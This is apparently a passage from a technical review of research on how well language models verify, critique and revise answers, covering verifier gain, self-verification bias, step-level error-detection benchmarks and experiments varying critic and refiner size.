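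This pattern also appears in programming, where code can be checked by running it instead of reading it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found on three sets of programming problems that wrong programs passed the checks more often when they came from more capable generators. For verifiers that give a score, though, Iyengar attributes the effect to how the acceptance threshold is calibrated. If a stronger generator's answers tend to score higher whether they are right or wrong, a fixed threshold lets more of its errors through, and a stricter threshold could catch some of them.

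This may also be relevant to Zhou and colleagues' result, in which verifiers accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers as generators got stronger. Error detection could therefore have fallen partly because verifiers accepted well-written answers more readily. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives a designer no threshold to adjust, but the designer can ask for a score instead or write a stricter prompt.

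The result implies that a strong generator is harder to improve by adding a critic, because the generator makes fewer errors and the critic catches a smaller share of them.

### When a 7-billion-parameter verifier did nearly as well as GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's verifier gain with that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and weaker model.

GPT-4o's advantage was small in three situations, for different reasons:

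- On very easy problems, both verifiers recognised correct answers well, and there were few errors to remove. If 95% of answers are already right, even a perfect verifier can add only five percentage points.
- On the hardest problems, neither verifier could judge the answers well.
- With a strong generator, both verifiers missed many of the errors.

The small verifier was an adequate substitute mostly because neither verifier helped much. In mathematics, both produced gains of about 0.1 or less in these situations. On language-reasoning answers from the strongest of the three generators compared, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than GPT-4o, although both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate overall because it accepted more of the correct answers.

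Between these extremes, GPT-4o was often worth using. The researchers suggest testing both verifiers on a sample of problems with known answers and paying for the larger one only if its balanced accuracy is clearly higher. In their trial, following this rule meant using the small verifier for the hardest problems and GPT-4o for the next hardest group. Results on new problems supported both choices, since GPT-4o added little in the hardest group and much more in the next.

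A strong verifier was most useful with weak to medium generators, whose errors are common and easy to see. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 percentage points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across the full problem sets, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one.

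On the same 181 problems, the researchers also included the strong-alone baseline:

| Set-up | Share of answers correct | GPT-4o tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | none |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 |
| Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4o as verifier | 95.4% | 193 |

Using GPT-4o as the verifier was as accurate as having GPT-4o solve the problems itself, and it used 60% fewer GPT-4o tokens (the words or parts of words that developers usually pay for). But Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, could already solve almost all of these problems, so the result may not hold for tasks it usually fails.

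These findings mostly come from models that are now well behind the best. When the researchers repeated parts of the experiment with the much larger Qwen3-235B, harder problems still raised its false alarm rate and stronger generators still lowered its error detection rate. Two models trained to reason at length showed the same two trends, although they also detected errors better on easier problems. Different prompts, including one that told the verifier to solve the problem first, did not change either trend.

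### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

A verdict on a final answer doesn't show whether a critic can find the faulty step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. They had three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours labelling each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

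The labels were strict. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

The researchers tested 29 verifiers, including the three models that had written the solutions. In one task, the verifier labelled every step. In another, it had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none.

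| Verifier | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps rejected | Flawed solutions in which it named the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve very hard maths problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain level of solving ability before it can verify at all. This result supports the reasoning-ability assumption more strongly than the plateau on hard problems might suggest, because these models varied more in ability and the best could solve some of the problems.

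The weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. This seems different from the earlier experiment, in which hard problems led verifiers to reject correct answers. One likely reason is that 78.5% of the solutions were to open-ended problems, many of which ask for a proof. Without a short final answer to compare with its own, a verifier has to judge the argument. Under the strict labels, one oversight can also count several times, because a verifier that misses an early error may then accept every step built on it.

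Verifiers sometimes accepted claims that the solution had only partly proved. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for a single input and then treated it as true in general. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step, but the human annotators rejected it.

Detecting that a solution was flawed was easier than locating its first error. The researchers also counted a whole solution as rejected if the verifier had marked any of its steps as wrong. By this measure, GPT-5 detected 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but it identified the correct first error in only 62.7%. Using the first step it had marked as wrong, instead of asking it for the first error directly, raised its balanced accuracy at finding the first error only from 70.6% to 76.7%. A critic that reliably detects flawed solutions can therefore still direct the refiner to the wrong step.

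The generator's strength affected error detection here too. Each of the three leading models found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, which were the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to detect, including for GPT-5, although GPT-5 wrote a larger number of fully correct solutions. So a generator's solving ability only roughly predicts how hard its errors are to detect.

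Pandit and colleagues also argue that verifying is easier than solving, so a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that the model got right with the share that it labelled correctly when checking its own work. The second share was usually higher. But the two shares would be equal for a verifier that accepted every step, and the second would be higher if the verifier caught just a few errors and raised even fewer false alarms. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a less capable model can check a frontier model's proofs.

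OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B was clearly better at verifying when it had more time to think. Its score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The score is a mean that falls sharply if a verifier is poor at either detecting errors or accepting correct steps. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. A model's solving score at one reasoning setting may therefore be a poor guide to how well it criticises at another.

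### Tests with models from 2026

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models at accepting or rejecting olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The frontier models were also more consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

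The smaller models erred mainly by missing errors, as weaker verifiers did with the olympiad step labels. Their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. In this paper, a "false negative" is a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, the opposite of the usage in Zhou and colleagues.

The examples also show another way that solving can interfere with checking. In some cases, a proof left out a necessary argument, and gpt-oss-120B supplied it without noticing the gap, then accepted the proof. One of the researchers' prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

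The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points, mostly because the model rejected correct proofs. That is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. Replacing a small critic with a frontier model but keeping an unsuitable prompt could produce a worse critic.

Similarly capable verifiers can also make quite different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether an AI agent's work meets each requirement on a list. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 was especially strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. But verifiers can agree much more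 on other tasks. Iyengar found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems.

Newer models can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that check an AI agent's work, which is a different skill from reading an answer and judging it. GPT-6 Astra came first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. For every model, false alarms were more common than missed errors.

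Naik and colleagues also tested whether the smaller models lacked the ability to find errors or just needed better instructions. An automated search produced 12 prompts for gpt-oss-120B, each with a different approach to checking. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the right error, according to labels written mostly by GPT-5 Mini. No single prompt came close to that total, and with the strictest one the model found 108 errors. These prompts also caused many false alarms, so the researchers built a second set that uses 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least eight of them approve it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models. The frontier models' verdicts used only one call each, so part of the small model's success came from the extra computation.

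## Does training a model to reason make it a better critic, and of whose work?

Reasoning training usually makes a model a better judge of other models' answers. It does much less for the model's judgement of its own answers, and may make that worse. Most of the evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. (A family is a group of related models of different sizes, such as Qwen3.)

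The paper's abstract and full list both give 37 models, but the main comparison covers only the 21 that had further training. The other 16 are base models. Twelve of these, all Qwen, appear in a separate comparison of models before and after further training. The other four, all Llama, were too weak to be useful in that comparison.

Three of the nine problem sets are generated puzzles: Sudoku, multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Two cover mathematics, one at school level and one from the AIME, an American competition. The other four cover common sense, graduate-level science, general science subjects and social sciences.

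### How verifier gain works

Lu and colleagues compare pairs of models by verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It depends on the generator's accuracy a, the verifier's false alarm rate F and its error detection rate D:

precision = a(1 − F) / [a(1 − F) + (1 − a)(1 − D)]

Suppose a generator gets 65 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 60 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Then 60 of the 75 accepted answers, or 80%, are correct, a gain of 15 percentage points over the generator's 65%.

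The formula describes a system that keeps drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one, and it doesn't cover revision. A much stricter verifier might accept only 20 of the 65 correct answers and 5 of the 35 wrong ones. Its precision is 20/25, again 80%, so its gain is also 15 points, even though it rejects 45 correct answers. With resampling, those rejections mostly lead to extra attempts, but in a self-correction loop all 45 correct answers would go to the refiner, which could make them wrong.

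To test the measure, the researchers paired 12 small models in all 144 combinations and let the generator try up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted which pairs improved most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three, which supports using it to rank pairs. It can still overestimate how much a pair will improve, because the formula pools all the problems. If the generator in the example always fails on the same 35 problems, resampling can't raise its score above 65%.

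### Own answers, family answers and other answers

Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family:

| Whose answers the model checks | Wrong answers accepted, as the verifier's solving ability rises | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | More | Smallest, and no larger for better solvers |
| Others in its family | More | Slightly larger for better solvers |
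| Other families | Slightly fewer | Largest |

Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a verifier that accepts nearly everything from a strong generator will still score well.

Further training widened the gap between how well the models checked other families' answers and how well they checked their own. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4 for the Qwen3 models. When the trained models checked their own answers, they raised fewer false alarms than the base versions but missed more errors, and their verifier gain fell. Both groups became better at checking other families' answers, especially Qwen3.

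Some of that fall in gain occurs because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to remove, but this doesn't explain the increase in missed errors. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the same training taught the base models the question-and-answer format.

The similarity between the two models mattered, as well as whether they came from the same family. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how closely two models' solutions to the same problems matched. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Across 108 pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, showed the same trend. Within families, gains were too small to show a clear trend.

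The four model families in the main comparison are also more closely related than they may seem. Two are generations of Alibaba's Qwen, and the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Only Llama 3 has a separate origin. So different training may be enough to make a model a useful outside verifier, but a different developer's name may not be.

These results also depended on the type of task. Logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics gave the largest gains, while factual questions gave much smaller ones. A Sudoku takes longer to solve than to check, because checking only requires looking for repeated numbers. Checking a claim about chemistry takes nearly the same knowledge as making it, so a verifier without that knowledge will be of little use, whatever model family it comes from.

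### Are a model's own errors special, or just harder to find?

In the comparison between families, part of a strong model's apparent bias towards its own work could reflect the difficulty of the errors. A strong model checking its own answers is checking a strong generator's work, and Zhou and colleagues found that nearly every verifier has more trouble catching strong generators' errors. When the same model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models.

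Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two effects. They tested six open models that answer questions about medical images, most with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Their analysis accounted for some verifiers being more lenient and some generators' errors being easier to accept.

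All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a model would accept an error from another model half the time, it would accept the same error from itself about 70% to 90% of the time.

When a model that had answered a question wrongly tried it again without seeing its first answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases. This suggests that a model often accepts its own mistake because it would make the same mistake again, and not only because it prefers its own wording. Repeating the review helped little. After a model had reviewed and revised its own answers for five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the data set, were still wrong and still accepted.

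These are small models reading medical images, and they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, so the rates won't apply to a frontier model checking a proof. But the experiment shows that a model's preference for its own errors can exist independently of the generator's strength.

### Why another check might find so little

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from reviewing their answers because they already reviewed them while writing. The researchers searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

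Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 attempts, and its own checks can catch 30 of them. If it answers without checking, a separate review by the same model catches those 30, or 75% of the errors. If it checks and corrects its work as it goes, only the other ten errors remain in its answers, and a separate review by the same model may catch none of them. Its error detection rate on its own answers would then have dropped from 75% to zero, even though its ability to check hasn't changed. A model that misses different errors could still catch some of the ten.

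The explanation fits the results, but the comparison behind it is weak because Qwen3 and Llama 3 differ in far more than how often they check themselves. A direct test would have one reasoning model answer each problem twice, once normally and once with its checking suppressed. The model would then review both sets of answers, and so would a verifier from another family, in case unchecked errors are easier for any verifier to spot. If the explanation is right, the model's disadvantage on its own work should shrink when it reviews the unchecked answers.

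Counting phrases also shows only that a model wrote something that looks like a check. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models recover from errors. It inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's working on a maths problem and let the model continue. On school-level problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error in the visible working but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases.

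The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that a right answer followed wrong working in at most 1.9% of all problems, but most problems had no wrong working to recover from. Among those with wrong working, the published shares imply that 0% to 11% ended in a right answer, depending on the model and the problem set. This is still far below the rate for inserted errors.

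The inserted errors went into all the school-level problems, more than 80% of which the models solved without help, whereas their natural errors came from the few problems they found difficult. The results therefore don't establish that a model can detect other people's mistakes but not its own, because the difference in difficulty could explain them. A fairer test would insert another model's mistake into a problem the first model had already failed to solve.

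Other results suggest that self-checking is useful for some kinds of model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured how well a model's verdicts on its own answers ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the score rose from about 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 0.89 for one with 7 billion. A reasoning model of similar size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, was not a strong judge of its own answers. These results are compatible with the larger study, in which Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 gained somewhat from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Song and colleagues, who found that self-checking improved with more training but studied older base models.

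### Training to solve and training to check

If reasoning training doesn't fully teach a model to check its own answers, developers could train that skill directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared the two kinds of training on three Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each model was rewarded for solving maths problems. Another was rewarded only for correctly judging its own answers to the same problems, which came in batches of half right and half wrong answers.

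For the smallest model, training to solve did not improve its verdicts on its own answers. All the models then judged solutions from a different model:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Verdicts correct before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

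The gap is large for the smallest model but nearly disappears at 7 billion parameters, where training to solve was almost as good for checking as training to check. With only three sizes tested, it's hard to know whether the gap would stay that small in larger models. If it did, the result would matter less for the frontier models that designers usually choose as critics.

More surprisingly, models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, they scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. The 7-billion-parameter checker also used only about a quarter as many tokens. The match means less for the smallest model, because training to solve had barely improved it. With majority voting on one of the sets, it solved 52.2% of problems before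 any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

Better self-checking helped the smallest model choose between its own answers. When the researchers added the model's verdicts on those answers to a majority vote, accuracy rose by 0 to 3.4 percentage points across four problem sets for the copy trained to check. For the untrained copy and the one trained to solve, the change ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.6.

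None of this measures whether the model can explain an error. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which a verifier without special training correctly rejects a solution but ends its feedback by stating that "the final answer is actually correct". A filter that used only the rejection would still work, but the feedback would give a refiner no reason to change the answer.

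### Do reasoning models locate errors better?

Locating errors is a closer test of critique than giving a verdict, and two sets of human-labelled solutions give opposite answers about reasoning models.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, mostly from competitions. The critic has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which contains 1,236 much longer pieces of reasoning about mathematics, programming, science and general problems. They came from three reasoning models and average about 4,400 tokens. The critic has to find every section that contains an error.

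| Critic | Reasoning model? | ProcessBench score | DeltaBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 87.9 | 19.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 71.5 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | not tested | 28.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | No | not tested | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 52.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 49.3 | 26.7 |

(The two scores are calculated differently, so only the order within each column is comparable.)

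OpenAI's o1-mini came first on ProcessBench but near the bottom on DeltaBench. Results were also inconsistent among models of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview beat Qwen2.5-32B by 22 points on ProcessBench, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 16.3 on DeltaBench, ten points below Qwen2.5-32B.

QwQ's lead also depended on the number of attempts. The table's ProcessBench scores for the Qwen and Llama models come from a majority vote over eight attempts. With a single attempt, always choosing the most probable next token, QwQ averaged 49.1, compared with 45.2 for Qwen2.5-32B and 58.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. Choosing tokens this way may be unfair to reasoning models, because Phan and colleagues found that it can trap them in repetitive loops. And o1-mini led with one attempt, so voting can't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage.

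Training for mathematics alone did not produce a good critic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5 on ProcessBench, while the general Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.2. On the hardest set of problems, the maths model located 19.0% of first errors and the general model located 36.6%, although both recognised more than 90% of the correct solutions. A model can evidently specialise in solving a kind of problem and still tend strongly to accept wrong solutions to it.

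The low scores on DeltaBench came mainly from missed errors. When o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 marked a section as wrong, they were right nearly as often as GPT-4o, but they found a smaller share of the errors. GPT-4-turbo found 57.2% of them and DeepSeek-R1 29.2%. One possible reason is that long reasoning often contains false starts. A critic used to reasoning this way may ignore an error if the reasoning later recovers from it, whereas the human annotators counted errors in every section. Both reasoning and non-reasoning critics also did worse as the reasoning they checked grew longer.

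Some evidence suggests that reasoning models can detect more errors than they report. Phan and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it recovered from an inserted error without mentioning it with its activity when there was no error, then added the difference back while the model searched for mistakes. On ProcessBench, this raised the share of faulty solutions that the model correctly judged by about 5%, and subtracting the difference lowered it. In a few cases the model also rejected more correct solutions, so part of the change probably came from the model objecting more readily.

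He and colleagues also found that reasoning models were worse at criticising their own work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, and QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed smaller drops. Again, the comparison did not account for the possibility that R1's errors are harder to find in general.

All these critics are now old models. In the later olympiad tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best at finding faulty steps, which supports using reasoning models to review finished solutions. DeltaBench is still a reason for caution about using them to review another reasoning model's long raw working, though its results are dated.

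### A stronger critic from the same family, or an equal one from another?

The evidence favours a stronger model from another family as the critic over either a larger model from the generator's own family or an outside model that is only as good as the generator. None of these experiments compared the last two directly, and the better choice between them probably depends on what happens to a rejected answer.

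Suppose that the generator again gets 65 of 100 answers right. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lu and colleagues found, with the stronger family member more lenient:

| | Stronger, same family | Equal, another family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 21 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 82% |
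| Verifier gain | 10 points | 17 points |

The outside critic is clearly better for a system that filters answers and tries again. In a loop that revises rejected answers, which critic is better depends on the refiner. If the refiner repairs 40% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 20% of the correct ones, the outside critic yields a net gain of about 7 answers and the family critic about 5. If the refiner repairs only 20% of the wrong answers and spoils half of the correct ones, the family critic gains about 2 answers and the outside critic has a slight net loss, because it sends ten correct answers for revision while the family critic sends two.

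The trial on problems with known answers that Zhou and colleagues recommend would supply all four rows of the table, as long as the solutions come from the generator that the system will use. This condition matters because a critic's record on other models' work is a poor guide to how it will judge the work of a closely related model. For a generator that already checks itself at length, a critic from outside its family is the better one to try first. The case for a larger model from the same family is strongest when the gap in ability is wide, or when the task depends on knowledge that the outside model lacks.

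## Does a better critique lead to a better revision?

A better critique usually improves the revision a little, but much less than a better refiner (the model that makes the changes) does. Two studies from 2026 that varied the critic and the refiner separately both found this. A third experiment from the same year found that a weaker critic made the results much worse. The difference probably depends on how much the refiner can work out without the critique.

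### Changing one model at a time

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3 models as the generator, critic and refiner, and changed the size of one model at a time. When they varied the critic, they kept the generator and refiner at 32 billion parameters. They ran one round of the loop on five tasks: planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster, and writing a missing sentence in a short story.

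The first three columns of figures show the gap between the best and worst results as one model's size varied from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The last column shows the average gain from adding the 0.6-billion critic, compared with having the refiner rewrite the draft without feedback. It has two values because the researchers measured the gain once across all generator sizes and once across all refiner sizes.

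| Task | Varying the generator | Varying the critic | Varying the refiner | Adding the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

(The figures are percentage points, except for the story sentences, which GPT-4 scored on a separate scale.)

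The critic's size mattered least on every task. On the programming task, the standard deviation of the results, a measure of spread, was 20.60 points when the refiner's size varied and 1.63 when the critic's size varied. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the critic's size again mattered least on all five tasks, although the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is "highly insensitive" to the critic's size, but their results support a weaker claim. On news summaries, the choice of critic changed the score by up to 8 points, more than the gain from using the smallest critic instead of none. On meeting planning, the two effects were about equal.

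The comparison with the refiner is also uneven, because the refiner writes the final answer. A refiner with 0.6 billion parameters limits the final program to what a model of that size can write, whereas a 32-billion-parameter refiner can ignore the advice of a 0.6-billion-parameter critic.

### Why a missed error may not matter

The researchers then hand-rated samples of 50 critiques from the smallest and largest critics. A complete and correct critique scored 5, a correct one that left something out scored 4, and an imperfect but harmless one scored 3. Misleading critiques scored 1 or 2. On the logic puzzles, 70% of the large critic's critiques and 64% of the small critic's scored 3 or more. When the large critic was misleading, the small one usually was too. The large critic's main advantage was finding additional errors.

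On the plan to meet Ronald and Nancy, the small critic's feedback scored 4 and the large critic's scored 5, because only the large critic caught the problem with Nancy's meeting. The small critic's omission could make the revision fail, because a plan that breaks any constraint counts as a complete failure. But the refiner is also given Nancy's hours. Lengthening Ronald's meeting pushes Nancy's back, so the refiner has to choose a new time for her anyway, and a capable one will probably check when she is free.

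A simple formula shows when a better critic is worth having. Suppose that it raises the chance that the critique names a given error by Δh. Let u be the chance that the refiner would find the error unaided, and let r be the chance that it can repair an error it knows about. If these chances are independent, the better critic raises the share of errors repaired by:

Δh × (1 − u) × r

With invented numbers, and a critic that raises the chance of naming the error by 40 percentage points, the gain looks like this:

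| Refiner | Finds the error unaided (u) | Repairs a known error (r) | Gain from the better critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 7 points |
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 7 points |
| Good at repairs, poor at finding errors | 10% | 80% | 29 points |

A better critic adds little for a strong refiner, which would have found most of the errors anyway, or for a weak one, which can't repair them. It helps most when the refiner can repair errors that it can't find. Tyen and colleagues thought language models were generally like this, and that view was much of the early case for a strong critic. When Yang and colleagues varied the critic, though, the refiner was their largest model and the tasks were fairly easy, so their test was closer to the case of the strong refiner.

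### What refiners do with good feedback

A weak refiner can also make the draft worse. With the largest generator and critic, the revision was worse than the first draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest refiner had spoiled a draft but the largest did better with the same draft and critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the small refiner changed parts that were already correct while trying to apply it. The large one generally made only the necessary edits. In the other nine, the small refiner followed misleading advice that the large one ignored.

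The 41 cases show that a poor refiner can fail even with a good critique, but the quality of the critique may still matter. Only 30% of the large critic's critiques of logic puzzles were misleading. If that share is typical, most failures would follow acceptable critiques even if misleading ones were somewhat more likely to lead to failure.

Models of about the same size can differ considerably in how often their revisions make an answer worse. In *CriticGen* (2026), models revised answers to meet individual items on a list of criteria. Mistral-7B made 27.4% of the answers worse, compared with about 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger Qwen2.5-32B made 4.3% worse.

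Small refiners can still gain a lot from information they lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a small and a large model revised flawed answers with and without external feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems the small model fixed from 26% to 53%, and the large model's share from 70% to 89%. The small model gained more, but even with feedback it fixed fewer problems than the large model did without it.

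Strong refiners also fail to use some good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers, along with full worked solutions where these existed. GPT-4.1 mini explained what was wrong with each incorrect answer without revealing the correct one, and the solving model could try again up to ten times. On competition maths problems from the AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to solvers not acting on clear and accurate feedback. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject from training explained this.

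Better feedback still helped in that experiment. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, compared with 46.7% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. This is a difference of eight problems in a set of only 30. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models with written critiques, also reports that models sometimes fail to follow a critique, and suggests this is because they haven't been trained to revise. If that is right, developers could improve the refiner by training it to revise, without making it larger.

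### What the critic comparison leaves open

Yang and colleagues started with a strong generator and refiner and measured how much a weaker critic hurt the results. The reasoning-ability assumption usually concerns the opposite case, in which a strong critic helps a weaker model. They never tested the 32-billion-parameter critic with small models as both generator and refiner. Their smallest generator had a 32-billion refiner, and their smallest refiner revised drafts from a 32-billion generator.

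The closest they came was a set-up with 8-billion-parameter models in the fixed roles. Their list of harmful refiners for this set-up covers all six model sizes, so they probably tested critics of all six sizes too. That would include a 32-billion-parameter critic with an 8-billion-parameter generator and refiner. They report only that the results followed the same general pattern, in which the critic's size made a comparatively small difference.

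Several features of the experiment could have made large critics look less useful than they are:

- The researchers limited meeting plans to five people and puzzles to ten cells, because even their largest model struggled with the hardest problems. A very small critic would probably miss more on harder ones.
- Every model could write at most 700 tokens at each stage. That leaves little room for long reasoning, which made gpt-oss-120B much better at checking olympiad solutions.
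- The 32-billion critic was reviewing drafts from an identical model. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers gained least when they checked their own answers.

The published prompts also have problems. Each contains a worked example for the model to imitate. In the critic's prompt for the programming task, the example feedback recommends building a frequency table, but the program under review already uses one. A critic of any size that imitated this example would criticise the original slow program instead of the new draft. The programming task was also the one where the critic's size mattered least relative to the refiner's.

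The generator's examples for meeting planning and logic puzzles are wrong answers. One plan has the traveller meet Emily at 8:08 pm, although she is free only until 3:30 pm. The refiner's prompt contains the corrected plan. Some of the improvement from draft to revision could therefore come from better instructions, as Huang and colleagues found in an earlier experiment. This doesn't obviously bias the comparison between critics, but it makes the gain from refinement harder to interpret.

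The results also cover only one round of critique and revision. More rounds would give a strong critic more chances to find errors, but they would also give any critic more chances to make the answer worse.

### A larger critic with the same refiner

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested larger critics with smaller refiners on 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench test, which have no single correct answer. They kept the draft and the refiner the same and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one.

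An AI judge, gpt-oss-120B, scored the quality of each critique without seeing the revision. It then scored critique adherence, or how faithfully the revision carried out what the critique asked for. WritingBench's own evaluator measured the gain, or how much better the revision was than the draft. All three measures used a ten-point scale.

| Refiner | Change of critic | Critique quality | Critique adherence | Gain |
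|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 to 32 billion | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 to 32 billion | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
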